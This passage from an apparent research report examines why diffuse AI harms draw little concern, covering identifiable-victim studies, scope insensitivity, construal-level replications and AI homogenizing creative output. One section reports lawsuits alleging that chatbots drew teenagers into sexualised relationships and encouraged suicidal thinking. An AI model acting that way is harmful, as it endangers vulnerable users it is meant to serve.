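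Vu and colleagues did find a different obstacle to generosity. Participants gave less to unidentified children when they could see how much each option paid them but had to click a button to learn what it would do for the child. Identifying the child made no detectable difference to this tendency. Most people who use an AI product similarly know what it does for them but would have to make an effort to find out what it does to others.

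*Victim identifiability, number of victims, and unit asking in charitable giving* (Moche, Karlsson and Västfjäll, 2024) helps show where the four-step account fails. In five studies with 7,996 participants, identifying a child strengthened people's feelings but did not increase the amount they said they would donate. In one study, people offered less after reading a personal letter from the parents of a child who had died of cancer than after reading a plain description of the hospital's work.

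The Rokia experiment also changed several things at once. Hart, Lane and Chinn (2018), in *The elusive power of the individual victim*, point out that only Rokia's version included a photograph, told a story, and explained how the money would help. The other version was a list of facts about populations that included adults. Hart and colleagues ran two experiments designed to remove these differences, with 924 and 1,085 participants, and found no significant difference between appeals for one person and appeals for many.

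The identifiable victim effect may still occur in some cases. Kogut and Ritov warned that the victims they used were attractive young children from the donors' own society. But the studies that failed to find the effect include some with large samples, some with real money and some outside the laboratory. *New study screens charitable giving research for findings that actually replicate* (Lake, 2026) reports that a review led by René Bekkers at VU Amsterdam found that the effect did not hold up in field experiments or in a registered report. Any general effect on individual giving is probably very small.

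### Ten thousand victims who count as a hundred

A simple formula describes scope insensitivity. If $N$ is the number of victims and $V$ is the weight that a person gives them all together, then

$$V = N^a$$

A single victim has a weight of 1. When the exponent $a$ is 1, total weight grows in proportion to the number of victims. When $a$ is between 0 and 1, each additional victim adds less weight than the one before. When $a$ is 0, a million victims have the same weight as one.

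If $a$ is 0.5, the weight is the square root of the number of victims. Ten thousand victims then get 100 times the weight of one, so each counts for 1 per cent as much as a lone victim. This share falls as the number of victims rises. The table also shows the result for an exponent of 0.32, an estimate from laboratory experiments on how people perceive death statistics.

| Number of victims | Weight if a = 0.5 | Share per victim | Weight if a = 0.32 | Share per victim |
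|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 10% | 4.4 | 4.4% |
| 10,000 | 100 | 1% | 19 | 0.19% |
| 50 million | 7,071 | 0.014% | 291 | 0.0006% |

The share per victim is the discount ratio if the benchmark counts every victim equally and gives the first one full weight.

*Public risk perception and emotion on Twitter during the Covid-19 pandemic* fitted a power curve to the emotional language that Twitter users in several countries used about daily Covid deaths. The statistically significant exponents ranged from 0.085 to 0.36. With an exponent of 0.36, a tenfold rise in deaths would make the emotional response 2.3 times as strong. With 0.085, the response would be only about a fifth stronger. The strength of the language in a tweet may differ from the weight its writer would give those deaths when voting or spending.

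Studies of willingness to pay come closer to measuring that weight. In a 1993 survey, William Desvousges and colleagues asked people what they would pay for nets to keep migrating birds from drowning in uncovered oil ponds. The answers were nearly the same whether the nets would save 2,000 birds or 200,000. If the amount rises by a tenth while the number of birds rises a hundredfold, the exponent is only 0.02. *The singularity effect of identified victims in separate and joint evaluations* (Kogut and Ritov, 2005) mentions a similar study by Baron and Greene, in which saving ten times as many human lives did not significantly raise the amount people would pay.

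Some of this has reasonable explanations. A household that would pay 50 dollars to save 2,000 birds would have to pay 5,000 dollars to save 200,000 at the same rate, and many households can't afford that. People may also answer such questions by naming what they usually give to a good cause. A low exponent in a survey of donations therefore doesn't show that people would want their government to treat 200,000 deaths like 2,000. *Beyond ordinal scales*, a paper on how to count animal welfare in policy analysis, calls this insensitivity to numbers well attested but acknowledges a debate about its size.

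Psychologists call the flattening curve psychophysical numbing. *Diminished neural responses for greater numbers of lives at risk* describes it as a possible reason humanitarian crises attract too little money, since they affect very large numbers of people, usually in foreign countries.

Some psychologists make the stronger claim that concern falls as the number of victims rises, which they call compassion fade or compassion collapse. *Compassion Fade* argues that feelings and donations are greatest for a single child. In one of Kogut and Ritov's experiments with real money, participants gave 10.71 shekels when there was one identified child and 5.03 when there were eight, which implies an exponent of about −0.36.

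Compassion fade, the tendency to feel less compassion as the number of victims grows, has not replicated well. In 2011 Cameron and Payne proposed that people deliberately suppress their feelings when they expect helping many victims to be costly. Their 120 participants felt less for eight children in Darfur than for one only if they expected to be asked how much they would donate. *Motivated Down-Regulation of Emotion and Compassion Collapse Revisited* (2022) reports the results of repeating the experiment with the same materials and 1,177 people. These participants felt more compassion for the eight children whether or not they expected to be asked, and the amounts they offered for one child and for eight did not differ significantly.

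Concern probably does rise with numbers, but slowly. The failed 2019 attempt to repeat Kogut and Ritov's study also fits this pattern. Participants offered about the same for eight dying children as for one, even though the drug cost the same in total, so the same gift would do eight times as much good. The result counts against the identifiable victim effect but is what scope insensitivity would predict.

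The two ideas fit into one formula for the discount ratio:

$$D = k\,N^{a-1}$$

Here $k$ is the weight given to a single victim, as a fraction of the benchmark weight. Identifying the victim would raise $k$. Identification multiplied gifts by 2.4 in the original Rokia experiment but left them roughly unchanged in the later studies. With 50 million victims and an exponent of $a = 0.5$, the factor $N^{a-1}$ divides the weight by about 7,000. So even if the original experiment had been right, sympathy for named people would explain much less of the neglect of large diffuse harms than insensitivity to numbers would.

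In the earlier example, 50 million people each lose 2 dollars and one named person loses 1 million dollars. The benchmark gives the diffuse loss 100 times as much weight as the named person's loss. Someone who instead weighs the 50 million people by the square root of their number, about 7,071, would value the diffuse loss at about 14,000 dollars and give the named person's loss about 70 times as much weight, even without any special sympathy for that person.

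If the expected loss of 2 dollars is really a one-in-500,000 chance of losing a million, the same person could instead picture the group as a hundred ruined people. The group would then get ten times the weight of the one named person, rather than a seventieth. How people picture a risk may therefore matter a good deal. Such a person should give more weight to a forecast that a change in software will ruin about a hundred people than to a forecast that it will expose 50 million to a tiny risk of ruin, though both describe the same harm.

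### One cause at a time or side by side

People respond better to numbers when they can compare options. In a study of separate and joint evaluations, Kogut and Ritov gave 185 students 20 shekels each and showed them one identified child, a group of seven identified children, or both. Students who saw only the child gave 9.50 shekels on average, and those who saw only the group gave 5.60. Students who saw both could give to the child or the group, but not both. They gave an average of 5.29 shekels to the group and 2.29 to the child, and twice as many gave to the group as to the child.

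The comparison reversed the order, but only because students gave less to the child. They gave the group about as much as when they saw it alone. Total giving was 7.58 shekels per student, less than the 9.50 they gave when they saw only the child. When students could divide their money between the child and the group, they gave 5.49 in total and split it fairly evenly. Small and colleagues' lesson about Rokia also made people more consistent by reducing what they gave to the identified child.

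Some comparisons increase giving to larger groups. In unit asking, a fundraiser asks how much a donor would give to help one person, then how much they would give to help the whole group. Moche and colleagues asked Americans to imagine donating towards Christmas presents for 20 children from poor families. Those who first considered one child offered an average of 89.92 dollars for all 20, compared with 47.09 dollars from those who did not. The gifts were hypothetical, but other researchers have also replicated the effect, according to Lake. Donors probably feel odd offering the same amount for 20 children as for one.

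These findings can be reconciled with the polls in which AI did badly as soon as voters had to compare it with other issues. The polls asked people to rank names of issues, such as "health care" or "AI", with no figures for how many people each would affect, whereas Kogut and Ritov's students could see one child on one side of the page and seven on the other. Kogut and Ritov cite work by Kahneman and Ritov in which people would pay more to save dolphins than to prevent skin cancer in farm workers when they considered each cause alone, but put the farm workers first when they saw both. Comparison probably helps a neglected harm only when it draws attention to a feature that people had overlooked.

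### Stories about AI

For an honours thesis, Tabi Ward tested how named victims affect concern about AI. *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid*, a post by the research team, describes the study. In June 2023, Ward and colleagues used ChatGPT to draft short stories about facial recognition bias, deepfakes, harmful chatbots, the design of chemical weapons and other risks, then edited them for consistency. Each risk had one story about an individual victim and one with statistics on the scale of the problem. The 1,794 participants, from the US, UK and Australia, each read one story and rated their concern about AI risks before and after.

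Both kinds of story raised concern, but the stories about individuals raised it slightly more, by 0.06 (b = −.06, SE = .03, p = .016; the sign is negative because the researchers coded the statistical stories with the higher number). The post does not give the length of the concern scale. If the 0.06 is in scale points, it would be 1.5 per cent of the range of a five-point scale, or 1 per cent of the range of a seven-point scale.

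The p-value and sample size imply a gap of roughly a tenth of a standard deviation, whatever the scale, or less if the analysis adjusted for people's initial concern. With a gap of a tenth, a randomly chosen reader of the individual's story would be more concerned than a randomly chosen reader of the other kind of story about 53 times in 100, compared with 50 if there were no effect. This gap is close to the largest effect on donations that the failed Rokia replication did not rule out, so the two results are compatible.

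The team also asked why the stories about individuals worked better. Their analysis attributed 0.04 of the 0.06 gap to vividness and almost none to readers' sense of control over the risk. The remaining 0.02 was not statistically significant. According to the post's text, readers found the stories about individuals more vivid, but the caption under the chart describes them as less vivid. The statistics support the text, because if these stories had been less vivid, and vividness made people more concerned, vividness would have reduced the gap instead of explaining most of it. Even so, the researchers measured vividness and did not vary it independently, so something else about the more vivid stories could have raised concern.

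The most compelling story, about a person harmed by a nerve agent that an AI had designed, was hypothetical, while the others came from news reports. An invented victim can evidently be as compelling as a real one, at least in a short experiment. This could help people warn about harms that have not yet happened, but it could also make people worry more about an unlikely danger than a common one.

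So small a gain in concern, which was already high in the polls, is unlikely to change what citizens do about AI.

### Two deaths and two laws

A named victim can matter even if the average person feels no more for that victim than for a statistic, because courts, the press and legislatures can respond to a single case. A lawsuit needs a plaintiff, a reporter needs someone to interview, and a legislator who wants to pass a bill needs a witness. The best-known AI cases of this kind are the deaths by suicide of Sewell Setzer and Adam Raine.

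Setzer was 14 and lived in Florida. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character.AI, a company whose chatbots play characters, along with its founders and Google. She alleged that a chatbot had drawn her son into an intense emotional and sexualised relationship. Character.AI and Google agreed in January 2026 to settle the case, so no jury decided whether the chatbot caused his death. Raine was 16 and lived in California. His parents sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged his suicidal thinking and discouraged him from confiding in his family. OpenAI has denied responsibility.

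New York and California passed laws on companion chatbots, which are designed to act as friends or partners. New York's law requires companies to have a procedure for detecting signs of suicidal thinking and referring users to crisis services, and to remind users at least every three hours that they are not talking to a human. California's law, SB 243, requires a similar procedure and adds protections for children, such as reminders to take a break. It also allows people harmed by violations to sue.

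The order of events matters, because a case cannot have prompted a bill that came before it:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| February 2024 | Sewell Setzer dies |
| October 2024 | Garcia sues Character.AI and Google |
| January 2025 | Senator Steve Padilla introduces SB 243 in California |
| April 2025 | Adam Raine dies |
| May 2025 | New York's governor signs the companion-chatbot law as part of the state budget |
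| August 2025 | Raine's parents sue OpenAI |
| October 2025 | California's governor signs SB 243 |

Raine's case did not prompt either law. Padilla introduced SB 243 before Raine died, and New York enacted its law more than three months before his parents' lawsuit made his death widely known. The lawsuit may have made the final votes in California easier, since the legislature approved the bill about two weeks later, but the state Senate had passed it in June.

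Setzer's case fits much better. Padilla's bill came about three months after Garcia's lawsuit, and New York's law less than seven months after. Garcia also campaigned for SB 243 in person. The case of Juliana Peralta, a 13-year-old in Colorado, suggests that publicity mattered more than the death itself. She died in November 2023, before Setzer, after confiding in a Character.AI chatbot, but lawmakers had not heard of her death before her parents sued in September 2025.

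If named victims do speed up laws, they may do it by giving courts and legislators something to act on, without making the average voter keener on regulation. Research on public opinion gives some support for this explanation. Hart and colleagues review work by the political scientist Shanto Iyengar, who found that news about one poor person produced less support for welfare than news about poverty in general. Stories about individuals can lead audiences to blame the individual. In an earlier experiment by Hart, people were more willing to support climate policy after reading about many polar bears at risk than after reading about one.

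However, the laws may have come so quickly for other reasons. The victims were children, and both states were already regulating children's use of the internet. California had passed a law on the design of online services for children in 2022, and New York had restricted addictive social media feeds for minors in June 2024, before Garcia sued. Their legislators would probably have turned to chatbots at some point anyway.

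The chain of cause and effect was also easy to follow, whether or not a court would have accepted it, because the teenagers' conversations were on record and the lawsuits could quote the chatbot. Someone who votes differently after a year of reading false news has no such record.

Finally, SB 243 put little burden on companies, which can add a reminder and a referral to a crisis line without giving up their products. The day California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed it, he vetoed AB 1064, a stricter bill that would have barred companies from offering companion chatbots to children unless the chatbots were not foreseeably capable of certain harms, such as encouraging self-harm. He argued that it could lead to a total ban on minors' use of such products. Legislators had the same children in mind for both bills, so the victims cannot explain why only one became law. The difference in burden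 is a more likely reason, though the bills also differed in how clear their requirements were to companies.

Lawmakers have also acted on a diffuse AI harm without waiting for a well-known victim. In 2019, Texas and California passed laws that restrict deceptive deepfakes of political candidates close to an election. A faked video that misleads voters harms everyone who lives under the resulting government, and most of them will never know whether it changed the outcome. But the candidate in the video is easy to identify, and the legislators who passed these laws had all been candidates.

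## Psychological distance and abstract thinking

People may also give diffuse harms little weight because those harms feel far away. Psychological distance is how far something feels from oneself in time, space, social connection or likelihood. Construal-level theory, the best-known account of its effects, links distance to abstract thinking. The theory does not imply that bringing a risk closer will move people to act, though campaigners on climate change and other risks have often inferred this, and its central claim has done badly in large replications. There is better evidence that people who can picture a risk in their own lives sometimes change their minds about policy.

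### Four distances

People can directly experience only what is happening to them, here and now. According to *Construal-level theory of psychological distance* (Trope and Liberman, 2010), everything else is distant from the self in at least one of four ways: it is in the past or future, it happens somewhere else, it happens to someone else, or it is only possible. The more distant something is, the more abstractly people think about it, which the theory calls a higher construal level.

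When a wedding is a year away, for example, a guest thinks of a couple celebrating their love. The day before, the guest is thinking about what to wear and how to get there from the hotel. The guest's attention has shifted from why people do something to how they do it.

The proposed reason is that people usually know the gist of distant things but few of the details. *Dysregulation in level of goal and action identification across psychological disorders* explains that people learn this implicitly, so thinking abstractly about distant things becomes a useful habit. A manager planning a meeting for next year knows its purpose but cannot draw up a seating plan. Changing the room or date may also alter the seating plan, but not the purpose. On this account, thinking abstractly about distant events is a sensible response to missing information.

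### From abstract to unimportant

Epistemic degradation seems distant in at least three of the four ways. Much of the damage lies in the future, nobody knows how large it will be, and most of it will fall on other people. If the theory is right, someone asked about epistemic degradation will think of "trust" or "democracy" before thinking of a neighbour who cannot find out whether the tap water is safe after a flood. But the harm is hard to describe concretely regardless of distance, so abstract answers would not show that distance had caused them.

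People who use AI do not see its risks as simply distant. In *Between promise and peril*, Tang, Ou and Zheng (2025) interviewed 30 users of generative AI, who perceived near and distant risks and benefits at the same time. Some played down the risks and emphasised what the tools did well. Others protected their private data, checked the output or avoided relying on it. Thirty interviews cannot show how common each response is, and the researchers designed the study around construal-level theory, so they were looking for near and distant risks from the start.

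The precautions mainly protect the person who takes them. A user who checks a chatbot's answer avoids a mistake but does little to improve the information other people rely on.

Thinking abstractly about a harm also doesn't necessarily lead people to give it less weight. The theory describes how people represent distant things, and an abstract representation can make something seem more important. The wedding guest is probably more moved by the couple's love than by the route from the hotel. In 2008 Eyal, Liberman and Trope reported that people judged wrongdoing more harshly, and good deeds more favourably, when the acts were distant. This would make sense if distance made people think more about moral principles and less about mitigating circumstances.

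In 2012, Gong and Medin reported the opposite of the 2008 results. *Replication of Experiments Evaluating Impact of Psychological Distance on Moral Judgment* later described four larger studies that found no systematic effect of distance in time, but did find an effect of social distance consistent with the 2008 results. These findings offer little evidence that people excuse a wrong because it lies in the future.

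If distance lowers concern by making people think abstractly, the size of the effect depends on two links:

$$\text{effect of distance on concern} = a \times b$$

Here $a$ is the change in abstraction that distance causes, and $b$ is the change in concern per unit of abstraction, with all variables measured in standard deviations. If $b$ is zero, distance does not reduce concern by making people's thinking more abstract. If $b$ is positive, as the 2008 study would suggest for moral disapproval, distance increases concern this way.

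*“Proximising” climate change reconsidered* makes a related objection to campaigns that try to bring a risk closer. It argues that, according to the theory, reducing distance should change what people base their decisions on but should not in itself make them more willing to act. In two experiments that varied how distant climate change seemed, participants with a distant focus relied more on their scepticism when judging the risk and deciding whether to support action, while those with a near focus relied more on their fear.

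A simplified model shows why this matters. Let a person's support for action be

$$S = \alpha F - \beta K$$

where $F$ is how much more afraid the person is than average and $K$ is how much more sceptical. Suppose that a near focus gives $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\beta = 0.1$, and that a distant focus reverses the two. These numbers are invented. Someone one unit more afraid than average, and averagely sceptical, has support of 0.5 with a near focus and 0.1 with a distant one. Someone one unit less afraid than average goes the other way, from −0.1 with a distant focus to −0.5 with a near one. Bringing the risk closer raises support among frightened people, lowers it among untroubled people, and leaves the average where it was.

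The experiments support this only in part. Fear mattered more with a near focus when participants reported their own fear, but not when the researchers tried to induce it. People who report more fear may also differ from others in many other ways, and those differences may explain the result.

### Four experiments in 78 laboratories

The first link, from distance to abstraction, is the core of the theory, but researchers had published hundreds of experiments on the theory before anyone tested that link on a large scale. *Effects of Psychological Distance on Mental Abstraction* (Calderon, Mac Giolla and colleagues, 2025) reports such a test with 11,775 participants in 27 countries and regions, most of them young (average age about 22).

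The participants filled in the Behavior Identification Form, the field's most widely used measure of abstraction. For each everyday activity on the form, they chose between two descriptions. Locking a door, for instance, could be "putting a key in the lock" or "securing the house". A person's score is the number of times they chose the more abstract description.

Two of the four experiments repeated well-known studies with materials that the original researchers had supplied. In 1998 Liberman and Trope had asked 32 people to imagine doing the activities either tomorrow or next year. In 2006 Fujita and colleagues had asked 68 students in New York to imagine doing them in a new flat, just outside either New York or Los Angeles. The team found no suitable original studies for the other two distances, social distance and likelihood, so it adapted these designs. In the social distance experiment,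 a 24-year-old British woman might read about either Hannah, who was 26 and had much in common with her, or Paul, who was 44 and had little. In the likelihood experiment, participants imagined helping a friend to move house, with either a 95 or a 5 per cent chance that the move would happen.

The researchers measured the effect as

$$d = \frac{\text{mean score when distant} - \text{mean score when near}}{\text{standard deviation of scores}}$$

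In the experiment on time, people who imagined next year chose 9.41 abstract descriptions out of 19 on average, and people who imagined tomorrow chose 9.09. Scores had a standard deviation of about 4, so $d$ was 0.08.

| Distance | Original $d$ | Replication $d$ | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 0.92 | 0.08 | 0.003 to 0.16 |
| Space | 0.55 | 0.04 | −0.03 to 0.11 |
| Likelihood | no original study | 0.03 | −0.05 to 0.11 |
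| Social | no original study | −0.27 | −0.34 to −0.19 |

With a $d$ of 0.92, a randomly chosen person who imagined next year would think more abstractly than a randomly chosen person who imagined tomorrow about 74 times in 100. With a $d$ of 0.08, this would happen about 52 times in 100, close to the 50 expected by chance.

The result for social distance was the opposite of what the theory predicts because of a flaw in the form. People who rated the descriptions in advance generally found the abstract ones more positive, and participants tended to pick the more flattering description for someone like themselves. Once the researchers controlled for how positive the descriptions were, $d$ was 0.006. The same correction barely changed the effects for space and likelihood and raised the effect for time to 0.12.

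The form can detect changes in how abstractly people think. In earlier tests, directly asking people to think abstractly or concretely changed their scores by 1.42 standard deviations. However, the form covers only one aspect of abstraction, the difference between why and how. The theory also concerns other aspects, such as whether people think in broad or narrow categories.

Small samples probably explain much of the gap between the old results and the new. The typical earlier experiment on this link had 70 participants, while an effect of 0.08 takes about 4,900 to detect reliably. A study of 70 people that finds such an effect must greatly overestimate it, and such studies are more likely to be published. A 2015 review that pooled the published studies on time estimated the effect at about 0.5. In 2024, Maier and colleagues corrected the review's data for publication bias and estimated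 the effect of distance on abstraction at close to zero.

*Empirical Audit of Construal Level Theory* (2025), presented at a conference of the Society for the Improvement of Psychological Science (SIPS), reached a similar conclusion without depending on any one study or questionnaire. It repeated 20 randomly selected published studies with two and a half times the original sample sizes, 6,513 people in all. Nineteen failed to replicate. The average effect was a correlation below 0.10, or a $d$ of about 0.2 at most.

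### The reply from the theory's defenders

Defenders of the theory dispute the multilab project's result. *The Effect of Psychological Distance on Level of Construal*, a reply in the same journal, argues that the project fell short of the field's usual standards, citing inattentive participants, people answering in a language that was not their own, and translations that lost the intent of the materials. It also objects that the descriptions of distance were confusing, weak or mixed up with how positive the options sounded, and that the checks on them did not test the descriptions people had read. The reply cites contrary evidence, including recent large preregistered studies, as well as a reanalysis of some of the project's data and a new replication, which both found an effect of time.

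The complaint about inattention is partly right, since 21.5 per cent of participants in the experiment on time could not say afterwards when the activities they imagined were supposed to take place. But when Calderon and colleagues excluded these participants, $d$ was still 0.08, though the confidence interval now just included zero. If inattentive people showed no effect, more than 90 per cent of participants would have had to be inattentive to reduce a true effect of 0.92 to 0.08.

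Bad translations should have produced weaker results in some languages than in others. The project used 15 languages, and its results did not detectably vary by language or country. An independent translator also translated each version back into English as a check. Translation is therefore unlikely to have hidden a large effect, but these results don't address the point about people working in a second language, who may have taken part in any of the laboratories.

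The project had also measured how much the descriptions changed people's sense of distance. People rated "next year" as much farther away than "tomorrow", by 0.98 standard deviations, and the differences for the other three kinds of distance were even larger. As the reply notes, these ratings came from people who had taken part in a different one of the four experiments, and they rated distance in general terms, not the distance of the tasks in question. Still, laboratories whose participants felt a greater difference in distance did not find greater effects on abstraction. In the experiments on time and space, the descriptions were also nearly the same as those that had produced the large original effects, so if they were too weak in the project, they were presumably too weak in the original experiments as well.

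The case that distance makes people think more abstractly is stronger for distance in time. Sánchez, Coleman and Ledgerwood, in *Does temporal distance influence abstraction?*, took more care to make people imagine the future. They showed 520 students at the University of California, Davis, a calendar reminder of that day's date, asked them to pick the date one day or one year later, and had them spend a minute picturing their life at that point. Among the 485 who met the study's conditions, those who pictured the next year chose an average of 13.88 abstract descriptions out of 25, compared with 12.60 for those who pictured the next day, a $d$ of 0.28 with a confidence interval from 0.10 to 0.46. But they also list an unpublished 2009 study of 897 participants in which distance in time made people slightly less abstract, by a $d$ of 0.18.

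Bausenhart, Ulrich and Kaup (2023), in *Association between abstraction level and time*, found that people sorted words faster when words about the future shared a response key with abstract nouns, and words about the present with concrete ones. The pattern was largely absent for words about the past, even though the past is just as distant from the present. People may therefore link abstraction with the future in particular, rather than with distance in general.

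The evidence supports a small effect of temporal distance on abstract thinking, perhaps 0.1 to 0.3 standard deviations. The reply reports new results only for time. For likelihood and social distance, which matter just as much for AI's effects on society, the best estimates are close to zero. Even an effect of 0.28 could explain little neglect. If each standard deviation of abstraction lowered concern by half a standard deviation, which nobody has shown, concern would fall by only 0.14 standard deviations under the formula above.

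Calderon's team reasonably concludes that a theory meant to describe all human thinking should specify when its effects appear. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Psychological Theories*, a second commentary on the project, shares some of the doubts about its design and measurements, but recommends that researchers revise the theory openly as evidence accumulates rather than declare it a success or a failure. That is sensible advice for psychologists, but explaining why voters neglect AI's diffuse harms requires a theory that already works, and this one offers little help.

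### Picturing a risk in one's own life

Even if psychological distance hardly affects how abstractly people think, they may still give more weight to risks that feel relevant to their own lives. This claim doesn't depend on construal-level theory, and the failed replications did not test it.

In *The As-If Machine*, Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested it with software that helps people write a story about their own life after some event. A participant answers questions about their circumstances. One AI component uses the answers to write an opening scene, a second predicts how the event would affect this person, and a third turns the scene and the prediction into a plot. The participant then writes for six or seven minutes. When they pause, a fourth component suggests the next few words, which they can accept or ignore.

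The first experiment had 1,007 American participants. One group used the As-If Machine to write about waiting 14 months to see a medical specialist because the government had cut grants for training specialists. A second group read a story about a new immune therapy that cured a girl of cancer, and a third used the same software to write about something irrelevant, such as meeting a celebrity. The second experiment, with 894 people, concerned a cyberattack on satellites, and its comparison story came from a NATO workshop. The table gives the gains from using the As-If Machine, in standard deviations.

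| Topic | Closeness, against story | Closeness, against irrelevant writing | Policy attitudes, against story | Policy attitudes, against irrelevant writing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science funding | 0.36 | 0.80 | 0.16 | 0.10 (not significant) |
| Satellite security | 0.38 | 0.90 | 0.54 | 0.67 |

The software made both risks feel closer by almost the same amount, but it changed attitudes much more on satellites than on science funding. Ashkinaze and colleagues suspect that people had already made up their minds about science funding, which had received about 30 times as much news coverage in the previous two years. Political ideology also explained more of the variation in attitudes to science funding (3.9 per cent) than to satellites (0.7 per cent). In the first experiment, attitudes moved by 0.32 against the story among people who knew little about science funding and hardly at all among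 the rest.

The two experiments also used different measures, which makes them harder to compare. The first asked two questions about attitudes, one of them about how much American science had benefited the respondent personally over the past decade, which a story about future cuts could hardly change. The second used seven sliders, some of them about voting against a politician who cut funding for satellite security. On those, the gain over the story was 0.41. Voting intentions are closer to action than what most surveys measure, but respondents did not have to act on them or weigh satellites against health care or prices.

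Feeling close to the risk may not have been the main reason attitudes changed. In the satellite experiment, the researchers' analysis attributed 0.24 of the 0.54 gain over the story to closeness. Participants' comments suggest that some of the rest came from plain information. About a third of the comments on what had worked described discovering how much everyday life depends on satellites, for example for card payments. Even the 0.24 is uncertain, because the researchers measured closeness and attitudes at the same time and did not vary closeness on its own.

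All of these measurements came straight after the writing, so nobody knows whether the changes last. Ashkinaze and colleagues acknowledge that the software could also make an invented risk feel as close as a real one.

It is hard to predict how an exercise like this would change views on AI's effects on society. AI gets about as much attention as science funding, but polls in which half of American adults sided with neither party on AI policy suggest that, as with satellites, party loyalties have not yet settled people's opinions. The software might therefore change views on a less familiar harm, such as the concentration of power, more than views on AI in general. Ashkinaze and colleagues propose that people notice democratic norms, like infrastructure, only when they fail. If so, a story about a day without those norms might reveal a dependence that people had overlooked.

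A personal story can make readers lose sight of the policy, which is a particular drawback when the harm is diffuse. In the first experiment, about one in eight comments on what had not worked described this problem. One participant was "more focused on science funding in my own life than the overall funding". In the second experiment, the most common complaint was that the events were implausible, and one participant called the story "a bit too doomsday to be believable".

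Both problems would probably be worse in the example of 50 million people who each lose an expected 2 dollars. If everyone loses exactly 2 dollars, an accurate story about one person's life would describe a loss they barely notice. If everyone instead has a one-in-500,000 chance of losing a million dollars, a story about being ruined would be gripping, but it would almost certainly not come true for the person writing it.

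## Epistemic degradation and concentration of power as harms without a visible victim

Most people will have no particular event in their own lives to tell a story about as shared knowledge declines or power moves into fewer hands, because each person's share of the harm may be too small to notice. There is good evidence that AI is changing how people produce and share knowledge. The evidence that this does serious harm is weaker, and the case that AI concentrates power still rests mostly on argument.

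### How everyone can miss a large loss

A programmer whose code keeps failing can ask a chatbot instead of posting the question on Stack Overflow, a website where programmers publicly answer one another's questions. The chatbot may fix the fault within seconds, but the exchange stays private, so the next programmer with the same fault will not find it in a search. That programmer won't notice that an answer is missing, and will probably ask a chatbot too.

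*The tragedy of the cognitive commons* (Kallel, 2026) cites a 25 per cent decline in public knowledge sharing on Stack Overflow, a loss that appears only when someone counts posts across the whole site. Programmers who start work now never knew the site when it was busier and may take the present level for normal.

Some arithmetic shows why personal experience is such a poor detector. Suppose that half of a country's adults can tell a real news report from a fabricated one, and that this share falls by a fifth of a percentage point a year. In a country with 250 million adults, the number who can tell the difference shrinks by half a million every year. To notice, an observer has to compare a group of people now with a group later. The smallest change that the comparison will reliably detect is roughly

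$$2.8\sqrt{\frac{2p(1-p)}{n}}$$

where $p$ is the share at the start and $n$ is the number of people in each group. (The 2.8 gives an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real change at the usual 5 per cent significance level.) Someone who judges by 50 acquaintances could detect a fall of 28 percentage points, which would take 140 years. A survey of 10,000 people could detect a fall of 2 points, which would take ten.

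### Better stories that are more alike

Doshi and Hauser (2024), in *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity*, found that getting story ideas from AI produced a private gain and a shared loss. They asked 293 people in the United Kingdom to write an eight-sentence story about an adventure at sea, in the jungle or on another planet. One group wrote unaided, a second could ask GPT-4 for one three-sentence story idea, and a third could ask for up to five. Then 600 readers, who did not know which writers had had help, rated up to six stories each.

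Readers rated the stories from the five-idea group 8.1 per cent higher for novelty (an average of about 4.15 rather than 3.84 on a nine-point scale) and 9.0 per cent higher for usefulness. Usefulness meant how well a story suited its audience and how likely it was to become a publishable book. Writers who had scored low on a creativity test gained most, and those who had scored high gained little or nothing.

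Doshi and Hauser also used software to turn each story into a list of numbers representing its meaning, then measured how close each story was to the average of the others in its group on a scale from 0 to 100. Access to five AI ideas raised this similarity by 0.718 points, and access to one idea raised it by 0.871. The unaided stories spanned only 8.10 points, so the increases were 8.9 and 10.7 per cent of that range.

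The p-value and group sizes imply that the gap between the five-idea group and the unaided group was about 0.4 standard deviations. If one story were picked at random from each group, the five-idea story would be closer to its group's average than the unaided story was to its own about 62 times in 100. Someone reading six stories almost certainly would not notice that difference, but may well notice that some of the stories are better.

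The writers noticed neither effect. Those who could use AI rated their own stories no more novel or useful than the unaided writers rated theirs, so they would have learned of the gain only from their readers. Doshi and Hauser worry that writers who discover that AI improves their ratings will have a reason to use it more, even as stories in general grow more alike.

Later studies suggest that the convergence depends heavily on how people use the AI. In the 2024 experiment, every writer who asked for an idea on a given topic triggered the same fixed prompt. *Diverse AI Personas Can Mitigate the Homogenization Effect in Human-AI Collaborative Ideation* (2025) extended the experiment by having AI write 300 plots as ten different personas, and writers who drew on these plots produced stories as varied as those of unaided writers. In *Designing human and generative AI collaboration* (2024), the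 similarity of the genres that writers combined rose from 0.53 to about 0.59 when AI took over the ideas and the outline, but did not rise significantly when people kept a part in that work. *The Dynamics of Collective Creativity in Human-AI Hybrid Societies* (2025) compared networks of people, of AI systems and of both over repeated rounds of story-writing. The mixed networks' stories were about as varied as the human networks' at the start and the most varied of the three by the end.

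Other studies, by contrast, have found that AI makes collective output narrower. *Individual Gain, Collective Loss* (2026) reviews three studies by Moon, Green and Kushlev in which essays by people added two to eight times as much variety to the whole collection as essays by GPT-4 did. It also describes an experiment in which people who brainstormed with ChatGPT produced more closely clustered ideas than those who worked without it. But *Dynamics of Collective Diversity in Human-AI Co-Creation for Creative Tasks* (2026) points out that such studies have covered only a few fixed combinations of AI systems, tasks and users. The two sets of results together show that AI can narrow collective output but does not always do so. The effect in ordinary use depends on whether millions of people, who mostly use a handful of chatbots, behave more like writers sharing one prompt or like writers drawing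 on ten personas.

### Fewer public answers and the collapse of knowledge

Similar stories are a mild harm. A shrinking stock of public knowledge would be more serious, and *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) reviews evidence that it has begun to shrink in places. In two of the studies it cites, del Rio-Chanona and colleagues attribute the fall in activity on Stack Overflow to people turning to generative AI, and Lyu and colleagues found that people read and wrote less on Wikipedia in the areas where ChatGPT is a good substitute for it.

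Fewer posts do not necessarily mean less knowledge. If chatbots answer questions that people have already asked many times, a site may lose a quarter of its posts but very little of its value. A count of posts does not show whether the missing posts would have repeated old questions or given new answers to hard ones.

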